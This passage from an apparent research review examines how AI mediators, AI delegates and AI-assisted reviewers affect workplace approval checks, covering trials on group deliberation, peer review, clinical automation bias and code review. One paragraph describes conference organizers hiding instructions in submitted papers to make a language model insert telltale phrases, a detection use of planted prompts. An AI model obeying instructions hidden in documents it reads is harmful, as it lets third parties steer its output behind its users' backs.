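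This trial measured the quality of discussion. The groups had no decision to get right, and preparation took seven minutes in every condition, but one result bears on speed. Participants in all three conditions changed their opinions by about the same total amount, 0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. Those who used the chatbot made more of that change before the discussion (0.42 points, against 0.24 for the video group) and less during it. If the same happened among department heads, each could do some of the rethinking alone, at a convenient time, leaving less to do in the meeting. Whether the meeting would end sooner or reach a better decision is untested.

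### Dissenters and losers

A security reviewer is often junior to the executive whose launch she is reviewing. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this situation than other trials. The researchers put 96 Koreans into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. Each group spent 20 minutes discussing whom to promote and another 20 discussing which contractor to hire. The instructions steered seniors towards safe options and juniors towards bold ones.

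Every group did one task without AI and the other with one of two tools. The first tool posted its own counterarguments to the majority's view. The second did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this private channel, so they couldn't tell when an objection came from the junior.

The private channel made juniors feel less safe speaking up. On a seven-point scale, their sense of safety averaged 4.25 without AI, 4.08 when the AI raised its own counterarguments and 3.17 with the private channel. Juniors who used the channel typed more but felt more excluded. Interviews suggest this was because some of them watched the group pass over their arguments. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." People take a head of security's objection seriously partly because she made it and can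 act on it, and an anonymous relay removes both reasons.

The AI's own counterarguments made juniors more satisfied with the outcome, but final decisions hardly changed, following the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. This should worry a company that surveys its reviewers to find out whether its checks work, because reviewers can feel better about a process that still overrules them. Only 12 juniors used each tool, so the numbers are rough. The trial measured dissent and satisfaction but couldn't test speed, because the time was fixed at 20 minutes. The task also had no right answer, so the trial can't show whether the seniors should have listened.

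Someone who loses an argument can also slow things down afterwards by appealing or cooperating reluctantly. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people accept a decision that goes against them. The 181 participants voted on three workplace policies, including a $30 minimum wage, and each then saw a simulated decision against their own view. Some first used a display that placed other people on a scale of support and played recordings of them explaining their experiences, taken from AI-led interviews of about 45 minutes.

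Participants who used the display trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt they understood it better, by 0.77. Their willingness to abide by it rose by 0.34, though this estimate is less certain. Their opinion of the policy didn't measurably change. Giving an interview made people feel heard but weakened the display's effect on trust, perhaps because those people felt more invested and took the defeat harder.

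This is useful evidence that showing losers the reasons behind a decision can soften the loss. However, the researchers chose which profiles to show so that average support in the display matched the simulated result. Supporters of the minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse, so trust rose whichever way the decision went. A manager could misuse the same display to get a security team to stop objecting. The trial measured only perceptions. A company would need to measure whether the losing department appeals less often and does its part of the work.

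### Consent by delegate

The Habermas Machine speeds up mediation, but people still have to write, read and return for the next round. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) cites that limit and presents a public website where AI delegates deliberate instead of their users. A delegate interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It checks open discussions at intervals the user has set and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion, may propose a group statement, and ranks everyone's statements. The Schulze method then determines the winning statement.

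Users can correct anything their delegate has done, and a weekly email shows them the action that seems most likely to misrepresent them. By May 2026, the site's 159 delegates had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

The delegates' opinions were probably more alike than their users' opinions. On a scale where 1 means identical in content, opinions that delegates wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the specific topic, though there were only 33 of those. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Opinions from delegates that users ran on their own software were just as alike, and longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. The most likely explanation is that the delegates use the model's own views on anything their notes don't cover. If three veto holders used such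 delegates, some of their agreement would come from the model.

Users hardly ever checked their delegates' opinions. Of 91 people whose delegates had submitted an opinion through the site, 8 had ever revised one. Most corrections updated the delegate's notes, and so its future opinions, but not similar opinions it had already given elsewhere. Low and colleagues warn that delegates could distort results while "creating the appearance of broad participation".

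Agreement among delegates also tended to be vague. The researchers asked two AI models to judge how closely each winning statement matched the delegates' views and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The site's method matched the delegates' views best, but the two models gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable. A single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but its statements matched the delegates' views less closely. Every department would approve a statement such as "the company will take customers' security seriously", but it would not settle their dispute.

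When a head of security signs off on a proposal, her colleague learns that someone with her expertise looked for reasons to refuse and found none. He also gets a commitment that she won't reopen the matter next month. An AI delegate's consent gives him that first assurance only if the delegate has examined the file by her criteria. The commitment is harder to provide. On Habermolt, a user can change her delegate's position at any time, and the site recalculates the result. If a company allowed this, sales could spend a month building on an approval that security then withdrew, but if it didn't, security would be bound by a decision that nobody in the department had read.

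With users as passive as Habermolt's, a compromise such as a two-day withdrawal period would mean that nearly everything was approved by default.

When somebody adds a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing delegate's ranking until the delegate judges it. That is a reasonable neutral assumption in a vote, but it would be dangerous in an approval process where people hold vetoes. A contract clause that the head of security had never seen would rank above the options she dislikes most.

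A high accuracy score would not settle the matter either. Low and colleagues cite a standard proposed by Jarrett and colleagues, under which a good delegate leads the group to the outcome its user would have produced in person. Suppose the head of security would refuse 2 proposals in 100. A delegate that approved everything would match her outcome 98% of the time, but it would be useless as a check. Only the two refusals matter, and the delegate has few examples to learn them from.

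Veto holders also probably need delegates less than citizens do. At 15 minutes a question, 40 disputes a year would take a department head ten hours. With 500 a year, they would take 125 hours, about three working weeks, and delegation becomes tempting. A safer delegate could ask questions, request changes and refuse, but could approve only files that fall within limits she has written down, so its mistakes would mostly cause delays.

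### Email and meetings

The trials above took place outside the workplace. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment inside companies. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft worked with 7,137 employees at 66 large firms. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. The experiment lasted six months.

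Workers who used the assistant spent at least two fewer hours a week on email, but their time in meetings didn't change significantly. The researchers' explanation is that a worker can change her email habits on her own, but a meeting gets shorter only if everyone else in it changes too. This fits the delays at internal checks, where an assistant can help a lawyer read faster but can't make the head of sales concede.

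In a companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, Dillon and colleagues give a further reason not to expect shorter meetings. If AI transcribes and summarises meetings well, they become more useful, and people are as likely to move more work into them as to spend less time in them. A company might therefore get better discussion between departments without making decisions faster.

Microsoft sells the product, so its researchers had little reason to play down the effect on meetings, which makes that finding more credible. But the finding may not last, because the assistant was new and random assignment meant that many participants worked with colleagues who didn't have it. A firm that gave it to everyone and redesigned its approval meetings around it might see a change that couldn't have shown up in this experiment. The experiment also didn't measure how long decisions took or how good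 they were.

### The objection from democratic theory

The philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that language models should stay "well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes". They sort existing projects by whether the model summarises people's views, combines them into a position, represents individuals, or facilitates their discussion, and find the record mixed. They think language models are better used in informal public debate, where people look for information and hold leaders to account.

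Part of the argument is that some steps in democracy have value in themselves, and automating them destroys that value. A citizen who votes is exercising a right, and software that correctly predicts her vote doesn't exercise it for her. The rest is that people with conflicting interests and values need a procedure they can all see is fair, especially when some have much more power than others, and that it is a mistake to replace such a procedure with a prediction of what everyone would accept.

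The first part applies only weakly inside a company. A finance department has no right to its veto comparable to a citizen's right to vote. The firm gave it the veto to catch bad spending, and could reasonably replace it with something that catches more. The second part applies almost unchanged. Departments have conflicting interests and unequal power, and a department that can't see why the mediator chose one compromise over another will suspect the people who configured it.

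Tessler and colleagues accept that a language model's opacity can undermine trust in its output. To address the concern about fairness, they would put the principle of fairness in the voting rule, which people can inspect and change, and keep monitoring whether the system follows it. The drafting and the predicted rankings would still be hard to inspect. The design's best protection against a bad prediction is that group members rank the leading statements themselves.

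Evidence on how well models capture people's views is encouraging for drafting. Lazar and Manuali cite *Generative Social Choice*, by Fish and colleagues, in which 84% of participants thought that the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". If the same rate held independently for three veto holders, the draft would still have a 41% chance of failing to capture at least one of their views that well. If the three read the draft before it takes effect, a failure means another round of drafting, but if delegates approve it for them, nobody finds out until later.

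### Volunteers with nothing to lose

The table sets out what each trial measured and what was at stake for the people in it.

| Trial | Time | Main measurements | Stakes for participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Seconds for a draft, against minutes for a human | Endorsement, change of opinion | None |
| Alsobay and colleagues | Fixed at 10 minutes | Facts shared, correct decisions, satisfaction | Flat payment |
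| Li and colleagues | Preparation fixed at 7 minutes | Quality of discussion, empathy | Small bonus for active members |
| Lee and colleagues | Fixed at 20 minutes a task | Safety of dissent, satisfaction | Juniors believed seniors controlled their pay |
| Fulay and colleagues | Not tested | Trust, willingness to comply | Simulated decision |
| Low and colleagues | Not tested | Similarity of opinions, corrections | None |

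Nobody in these trials held a binding veto. Volunteers gave up nothing by endorsing a statement on the voting age and gained nothing by rejecting it, so they had good reason to write what they thought. A department head who can expect a better deal by holding out has a reason to misdescribe her position from step 1, and the Habermas Machine bases its predictions on that description. The trials are therefore good evidence about the search for wording, where AI mediation should help most anyway, but they provide no evidence about how long someone holds out.

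The trials may also understate what AI could do in a firm. Colleagues, unlike strangers, share an employer and have to keep working together. Several of the systems used models that are now old, and a mediator with access to a company's records could check claims that go unchecked when volunteers share opinions. However, in the one trial whose task had a correct answer, AI improved discussion but not decisions, so a company shouldn't assume that reviewers who agree more smoothly also catch more problems.

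A trial with real vetoes would not be hard to design. Each group would have three members with private information and conflicting payoffs, and any member could block a proposal. The researchers would pay members according to the results. Some proposals would contain a flaw that one member had the information to spot. Each group would work with an AI mediator, a human mediator or none, and would stop as soon as it reached a decision. The researchers would record how long each group took and how many flawed proposals got through.

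Such a trial would need about 200 flawed proposals in each condition to detect a rise in that share from 10% to 20%. With 70 groups in each condition, as Alsobay and colleagues had, that is about three per group. If one proposal in four were flawed, each group would review twelve proposals, which would take two hours at ten minutes each. Flawed proposals would be rarer in a real company, and reviewers who expect one in four are probably more alert than those who expect one in a hundred.

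## Experiments on reviewers who use AI

The mediation trials tested whether AI can help a group agree. Reviewers look for problems in a proposal, so the question here is whether AI makes them catch more, catch fewer or just finish sooner. Few of the relevant experiments involved corporate approvals. The best ones come from software, scientific peer review and medicine, where many people do comparable reviews and, at least in medicine, researchers often know the right answer.

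### An extra reviewer for risky code

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a test within Meta's engineering organization. It covered the 5% of pull requests that a language model rated most likely to cause an incident, a total of 15,794 over five weeks. A random half went through a stricter process, in which software added a reviewer who knew the relevant code or had recently worked with the pull request's author. If the author tried to merge the change without approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one, a warning appeared. The author could clear the warning by getting the approval or by adding a way to switch the change off quickly, or could bypass it by giving a reason, so the added reviewer had no veto.

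| Outcome | Difference from ordinary review |
|---|---|
| Changes that authors abandoned | +13.1% |
| Changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Reviewers' comments | +6.2% |
| People commenting | +5.6% |
| Formal rejections | No detectable difference |
| Time reviewers spent looking at the change | +1.0% |
| Time from submission to completion | +0.45% |

The stricter process added only 0.45% to the time a change took, which is 13 minutes for a two-day change. But authors could bypass the warning instead of waiting for a slow reviewer, so a binding veto might have added more delay.

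The gain in scrutiny is harder to judge. Adding a reviewer almost automatically adds comments, and reviewers' total time rose much less than the number of comments, so they spent about 5% less time on each one. The extra abandoned changes may have been bad ideas that a comment exposed, or good ones whose authors lost patience. Authors also had a reason to rework a change until its risk score dropped, because they could then avoid the extra approval. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that a model produces the score and that they did not directly count incidents prevented.

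A second trial covered 5,372 of the riskiest changes over two weeks and compared two ways of picking the extra reviewer. Meta had tuned the old method to find people who would respond quickly, and engineers complained that they often lacked the right context. Reviewers picked by the new method wrote 9.9% more comments and accepted 7.8% more changes, with no detectable delay. The shares of changes that authors abandoned or made less risky did not measurably move. More than half of the weight in the new method's training target goes to the reviewer's past dealings with the author. A reviewer who has often worked with the author understands the code, but may also be more reluctant to reject a friend's changes. Meta counted the extra acceptances as a success, which is reasonable if reviewers picked by the old method ignored requests, but a reviewer who approved everything would also raise the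 acceptance rate.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomized trial of a similar idea, which measured deaths among 15,965 hospital patients and involved 39 doctors. Software analysed the patients' heart tracings. For patients in the intervention group, it sent the doctor a report and a warning if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group died, against 4.3% of the other patients, or about one fewer death for every 143 patients. The reduction was concentrated among patients the software had classed as high risk.

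The warning told the doctor where to look but left her to find out what was wrong, so she had no verdict to copy. This makes the study the best evidence that AI can strengthen a check by directing human attention. Whether such warnings would work as well for contracts depends on how well software can predict which ones are bad, and a company that signs a few hundred a year has far less data to learn from than a hospital.

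### Preferring a review to another

AI can also write the whole review. Gary King directs a Harvard institute that runs rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review papers before they are submitted to a journal. Inside Higher Ed reports that King and colleague Steven Worthington took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a matching review for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged every pair, and three former editors of leading journals judged ten randomly chosen pairs. The AI review won every comparison GPT-5.5 judged and 87% of those the editors judged.

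King and Worthington had expected the study to justify their service, so the result went against their interest. They also compared the AI with paid reviewers, who probably try harder than the usual volunteers. But the editors' part of the study is small. If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% is 26 of 30 judgements, covering only ten papers. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

A judge comparing two reviews can prefer the one that misses the most important error. Suppose a paper claims that a drug works, but its authors left out the patients who quit the trial. One reviewer makes twelve sensible suggestions about framing and figures but misses the omission. Another writes only two blunt lines to ask where those patients went. A judge who rates thoroughness and clarity may well choose the first review. To know that the second is better, the judge has to check the paper, and if both reviewers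 miss the problem, comparing their reviews can't reveal it.

Two earlier experiments at NeurIPS-type machine-learning conferences support this worry. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the researchers had padded without adding useful information. In the other, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. So a review's rating is a weak guide to whether it catches flaws, and the human reviewers are a low baseline for comparison.

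King and Worthington also warn that AI reviews could push individual papers, and science as a whole, towards the same arguments. They cite studies in which AI leans towards conventional and majority ideas. King asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be deciding what counts as good science. A company that used one model to screen every proposal would have the same problem with uniformity on a smaller scale, because an unusual but sound proposal would meet the same objection in every department.

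They nevertheless suggest that some journals could stop routinely using human reviewers. An author would submit the paper, an AI review made with the journal's official prompt, and a reply to that review. The editor could then run a second AI review with private prompts, which would make it harder for authors to rewrite a paper until the AI review was mild. The editor could also call in a human reviewer if necessary. King imagines the process taking a week and a half.

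### Planted errors

Planted errors, which Naito recommends for auditing human reviewers, can also measure what AI reviewers detect. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The models found nearly every error in his first set, which was too easy, so he also deleted text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. Of eleven AI systems, the best caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30, while all eleven together caught 93.

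The seven errors that nobody caught were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported every measure and every exclusion, and no system flagged the omission. An approval file can have a similar gap, for example if a supplier leaves out last year's data breach. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed a given error about once in 6,500 times. All eleven missed the same seven out of 100, partly because several of them were versions of the same model.

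Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the time such a tool saves depends on them. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. If a human reviewer needs five minutes to check each comment, she spends more than four hours per paper, which could easily be longer than reviewing it without the tool. She could save that time by trusting the comments, but nobody knows how many of them were right. Litvak also had no human reviewers for comparison, did not check all the planted errors by hand, and warns that natural errors may differ from planted ones.

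He used a language model to decide whether a system's comment matched a planted error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does this step more carefully, using a panel of three models from different companies and a second look at doubtful cases. All three models agreed in 91.6% of cases. That is good evidence that the judgments are consistent, but weaker evidence that they are accurate, since models from different companies also share mistakes.

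### Feedback on human reviews

A more modest use of AI is to suggest improvements to reviews that people have written. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested this at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, an AI system checked it for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. The system posted suggestions only if they passed automated tests, and only the reviewer and the conference organizers could see them.

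The system sent feedback on 18,946 randomly selected reviews, and 26.6% of those reviewers revised their text, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. Authors and reviewers also wrote longer replies to each other afterwards.

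This tool couldn't have helped reviewers catch many more errors, because its designers instructed it to improve existing points and not to propose new ones. But it could save time by making objections more specific. If a lawyer writes "liability terms are unacceptable" and the buyer has to ask which terms, the contract goes through an extra round of rework. A tool that makes her objection specific could save days, even though using it takes her a few minutes. Nobody has tested this in a company. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed and interviewed ICLR reviewers and found that they welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement.

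The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran a different trial in 2026. Some reviewers could use language models to understand papers and polish their own text, while others could not use them. Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 papers from the permissive rule to the ban and compared them with 15,191 that stayed under the permissive rule. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer. The senior reviewers who oversaw the process rated these reviews slightly higher, but their length may explain about half of the difference.

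Equal averages don't show that the two groups caught the same errors, since a reviewer could miss one flaw and notice another without changing the score. The groups also behaved more alike than the rules required. Among those who answered a later anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted using one in a forbidden way. The organizers hid instructions in the papers that would make a model insert telltale phrases into its output, and caught 398 reviewers who were also authors. The conference rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted. A company that wants one reviewer to read a contract without AI, so that her mistakes differ from the software's, should not assume that a rule will stop her from using it.

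The evidence that AI makes reviewers faster is also thin. In the ICML survey, people who used AI said it saved time, but Kim and colleagues did not measure whether it did. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers found it easier to express their judgements with ChatGPT but took just as long overall, because they had to verify what it wrote. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial with 50 doctors working through written cases. Those with a language model took 519 seconds per case and those without took 565, an 8% difference that could be due to chance.

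### When the advice is wrong

In the same trial, the doctors with a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, again not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must have ignored much good advice. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI did improve doctors' performance, but *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctor and AI together still did not clearly beat the AI alone. Reviewers can therefore fail by rejecting correct advice or by accepting wrong advice. Only accepting wrong advice can let through a bad proposal that the reviewer would have stopped without AI.

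Researchers measure this second failure by deliberately giving people wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating 20% of the time when the suggestion was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rates were 18% and 55%.

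*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) tested whether an AI does less harm if it sometimes withholds advice. Clinicians working alone chose the wrong treatment 38% of the time. The error rate was significantly higher when the AI gave inaccurate advice, and it fell partway back, to 45%, when the AI could withhold that advice. But clinicians then became more likely to leave patients untreated who needed treatment. Some of them seem to have taken the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong. The same could happen at a company whose software flags the riskiest 5% of proposals, if reviewers check the other 95% less carefully.

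According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and that pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied citations using an AI that made its own mistakes. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them the AI's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. The physicians' error rate fell from 29.2% to 17.4%. Across 736 decisions, 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right ones became wrong.

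| Reviewers and advice | Error rate in comparison | Error rate with this advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, advice of ordinary quality | 29.2% (no AI) | 17.4% |
| *Selective Prediction*, inaccurate advice | 38% (no AI) | Above 45% |
| *Selective Prediction*, inaccurate AI that can abstain | 38% (no AI) | 45% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, wrong advice, least experienced | 20.3% (right advice) | 80.2% |
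| Dratsch and colleagues, wrong advice, most experienced | 17.7% (right advice) | 54.5% |

When a physician had been right and the AI wrong, physicians who thought a source supported the AI's answer gave up their own in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support in its sources. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, so harder questions may explain some of this gap. Even so, it is a reason to be careful with links in AI summaries, because a link to a page that only seems to support a claim may be worse than no link.

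These figures allow a rough estimate of how good a tool has to be. When the AI was right and a physician was wrong, the physician switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the physician was right, the physician abandoned the right answer 35% of the time. Suppose a company's reviewer behaves in the same way and her mistakes are independent of the tool's. If a is her accuracy alone and r is the tool's, the tool reduces her errors only if

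(1 − a) × r × 0.64 > a × (1 − r) × 0.35.

A reviewer who is right 70% of the time benefits from any tool that is right more than 56% of the time. That threshold rises to 91% for a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, and to 98% for one who is right 99% of the time. A mediocre tool would therefore do the most harm to the work of the reviewers a company trusts most. The estimate treats all mistakes as equally serious, which makes the tool look better than it is if it tends to miss bad proposals.

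How often the tool is wrong matters as much as how people respond to it. In a trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Accuracy got worse with AI in 0.6% of observations, and only 0.2% were clear cases of a pathologist adopting the AI's error. This is far less alarming than the mammogram result, where the researchers made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. A pathologist can look at the slide again, but a security reviewer may have to wait a week to learn whether a supplier patches its servers.

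### Short tasks, low stakes and no time to form habits

The physicians in the dermatology study answered 16 questions each, and the 50 doctors had an hour for up to six cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized evidence on AI diagnostic support uses fixed written cases or structured tasks. These give reviewers all the information they need, whereas reviewers at a company often receive incomplete files, and much of their skill lies in knowing whom to call.

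Wrong answers in these studies did not harm patients or the reviewers' careers. A security reviewer who blocks a launch may annoy the executive who decides on her promotion, and one who approves a supplier that leaks data may lose her job. Fear of blame could make her read more carefully, but it could also make her follow the software so that she can blame it if something goes wrong. Meta's engineers and the conference reviewers did have something at stake, but those trials had no list of known errors to check against. The medical studies of wrong advice had such a list but no real stakes. None of the trials described here combined real approvals, planted errors and a measure of time.

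The experiments differ most from office work in how long users have to form habits. Dratsch and colleagues built up trust with ten correct suggestions, while an office worker may see thousands before the first serious mistake. Meta's trials lasted five weeks and two weeks, and Paraspatki and colleagues say that this limits what they can infer about how reviewers change over time. Habit could also help. In the selective-prediction trial, clinicians who had used AI before did not show the increase in missed treatments. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends experimental designs for studying people who see an algorithm's advice repeatedly.

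Proposers also adapt to review. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and concluded that fixed tests can overstate how reliable AI reviewers are once authors can query them and adapt. They found much less direct evidence on how authors adapt after journals and conferences introduce new rules.

A trial in a company would be slow because good tools are rarely wrong. If a reviewer handles 500 files a year and the tool gives bad advice on 1% of them, she sees five such files a year. To collect 200, a company would need to follow 40 reviewers for a year, and someone would have to identify which files had bad advice.

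## Code review in software companies

Software companies keep better records of their main internal check, code review, than most firms keep of theirs. At most companies, a programmer can merge a pull request only after a colleague has approved it. The system that stores the code records when she submitted the change, who looked at it, what they wrote, who approved it and when it took effect. If the change breaks something, an engineer usually submits another pull request to reverse it, which the system also records. A company with a few hundred engineers can handle 7,000 pull requests a month, far more than the number of contracts its lawyers see.

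Weakening a check is less risky in software than in most other settings, though, because an engineer can often reverse a bad change within hours, while a company can't easily leave a bad three-year contract. Letting through a few more errors in exchange for speed may be worthwhile for code but not elsewhere, so the evidence on speed applies to other checks better than the evidence on harm does.

### Approval boards before AI

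Before language models, the argument was about a heavier check, the change advisory board. Many large companies sent software changes to these committees, whose members came from outside the team that wrote the changes. The best-known evidence on them comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group that is now part of Google Cloud. According to IBM, DORA collected data from thousands of teams and settled on four measures: how often a team releases software, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of changes fail, and how quickly the team recovers from a failure.

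*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, analysed survey data from 2014 to 2017. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board released less often, took longer over each change and recovered from failures more slowly. Their changes failed just as often as those of other teams. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the book's conclusion that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". Forrester's *The New Change Management* also found no link between sending every change to a board and a lower failure rate.

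These are correlations, and a company may set up a board because its releases keep failing. If the board then brought failures down to the average, the surveys would still show no difference. The result on speed is easier to believe, because a board that meets every two weeks delays any change that needs its approval.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British finance firms, also looked at these boards and found them largely ineffective as a control, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on software engineering, quotes the regulator's figures: the boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms they rejected nothing in 2019. A board that approves everything could still reduce risk by deterring bad changes, though the wiki concludes that such a board can't be filtering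 out risk. But effective deterrence should have led to fewer failures, and neither *Accelerate* nor Forrester found any sign of that.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* still says that heavyweight approval by people outside the team hurts delivery performance. It also says that companies keep a second person involved partly because regulators often require someone other than the author to approve a change, so that nobody controls the whole process alone. A company that wants software to give that approval therefore has to persuade its regulator as well as its engineers.

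DORA's 2025 report put AI adoption in software development at 90%, and DORA's four measures may need revising as a result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* points out that they are based on the assumption that people write the code. A team could release more often and finish each change faster by no longer reading its changes, and its measured failure rate would rise only if somebody noticed the failures.

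### A mandate to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal: within twelve months, use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

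Early adopters of AI were already more productive, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated AI's effect on output. The researchers instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after she first used AI, and adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. For example, if a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 when she started using AI, while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, her output would be up 30% and theirs 10%. The estimated effect of AI would then be about 18% (1.30/1.10). This method assumes that her output would otherwise have followed her colleagues'. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports that assumption but can't prove it.

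Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12% immediately, and the gain grew to roughly 50% with continued use. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests, up from 21 in early 2025. AI's share of the increase is uncertain, because estimates of the average gain from adoption range from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

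The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a substantive human review, defined as one that includes a written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that humans approved without comment stayed at about half.

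The counts behind these percentages show a rather different pattern. For every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025, it was handling 310 by April 2026, and the table applies the percentages to those volumes.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on two-thirds more pull requests than before, roughly matching the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading, and the extra code went through without it. Even before the mandate, 61% of changes reached users without a human comment, so AI made an existing practice much more common.

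These review figures describe one company over time and aren't part of the study's comparison of developers. Other things were also changing at the company. Late in the period, for example, it began sending some changes through AI review and auto-approval, so part of the fall in human review was deliberate.

AI-written changes took about 22% longer from the first commit to the end of review than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. Nearly all the extra time came after the author had finished. The wait for a first human response was about 15% longer, and the time from that response to the merge was about 20% longer. Reviewers wrote 9% more comments on AI-written changes, but the changes went through no more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have been more careful with code that no colleague had written. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239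 practitioners, is consistent with this. Respondents said they were more likely to withhold approval from an AI-written change when they were unsure about it, and that they wanted a clear statement of which person was responsible for it. These are self-reports, and reviewers, who are handling twice as many changes, may not read AI code as carefully as they intend when they are busy.

Changes that received a substantive human review were delayed the most. Before the surge, 90% of them were finished within about 63 hours. This time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged changes, it peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell because a smaller share of changes went through this slower review.

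### What the quality figures could miss

Reversals stayed roughly flat as a share of all pull requests, falling slightly. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so the extra bug fixes seem to reflect more activity in general rather than a greater need for repairs. The researchers reasonably conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

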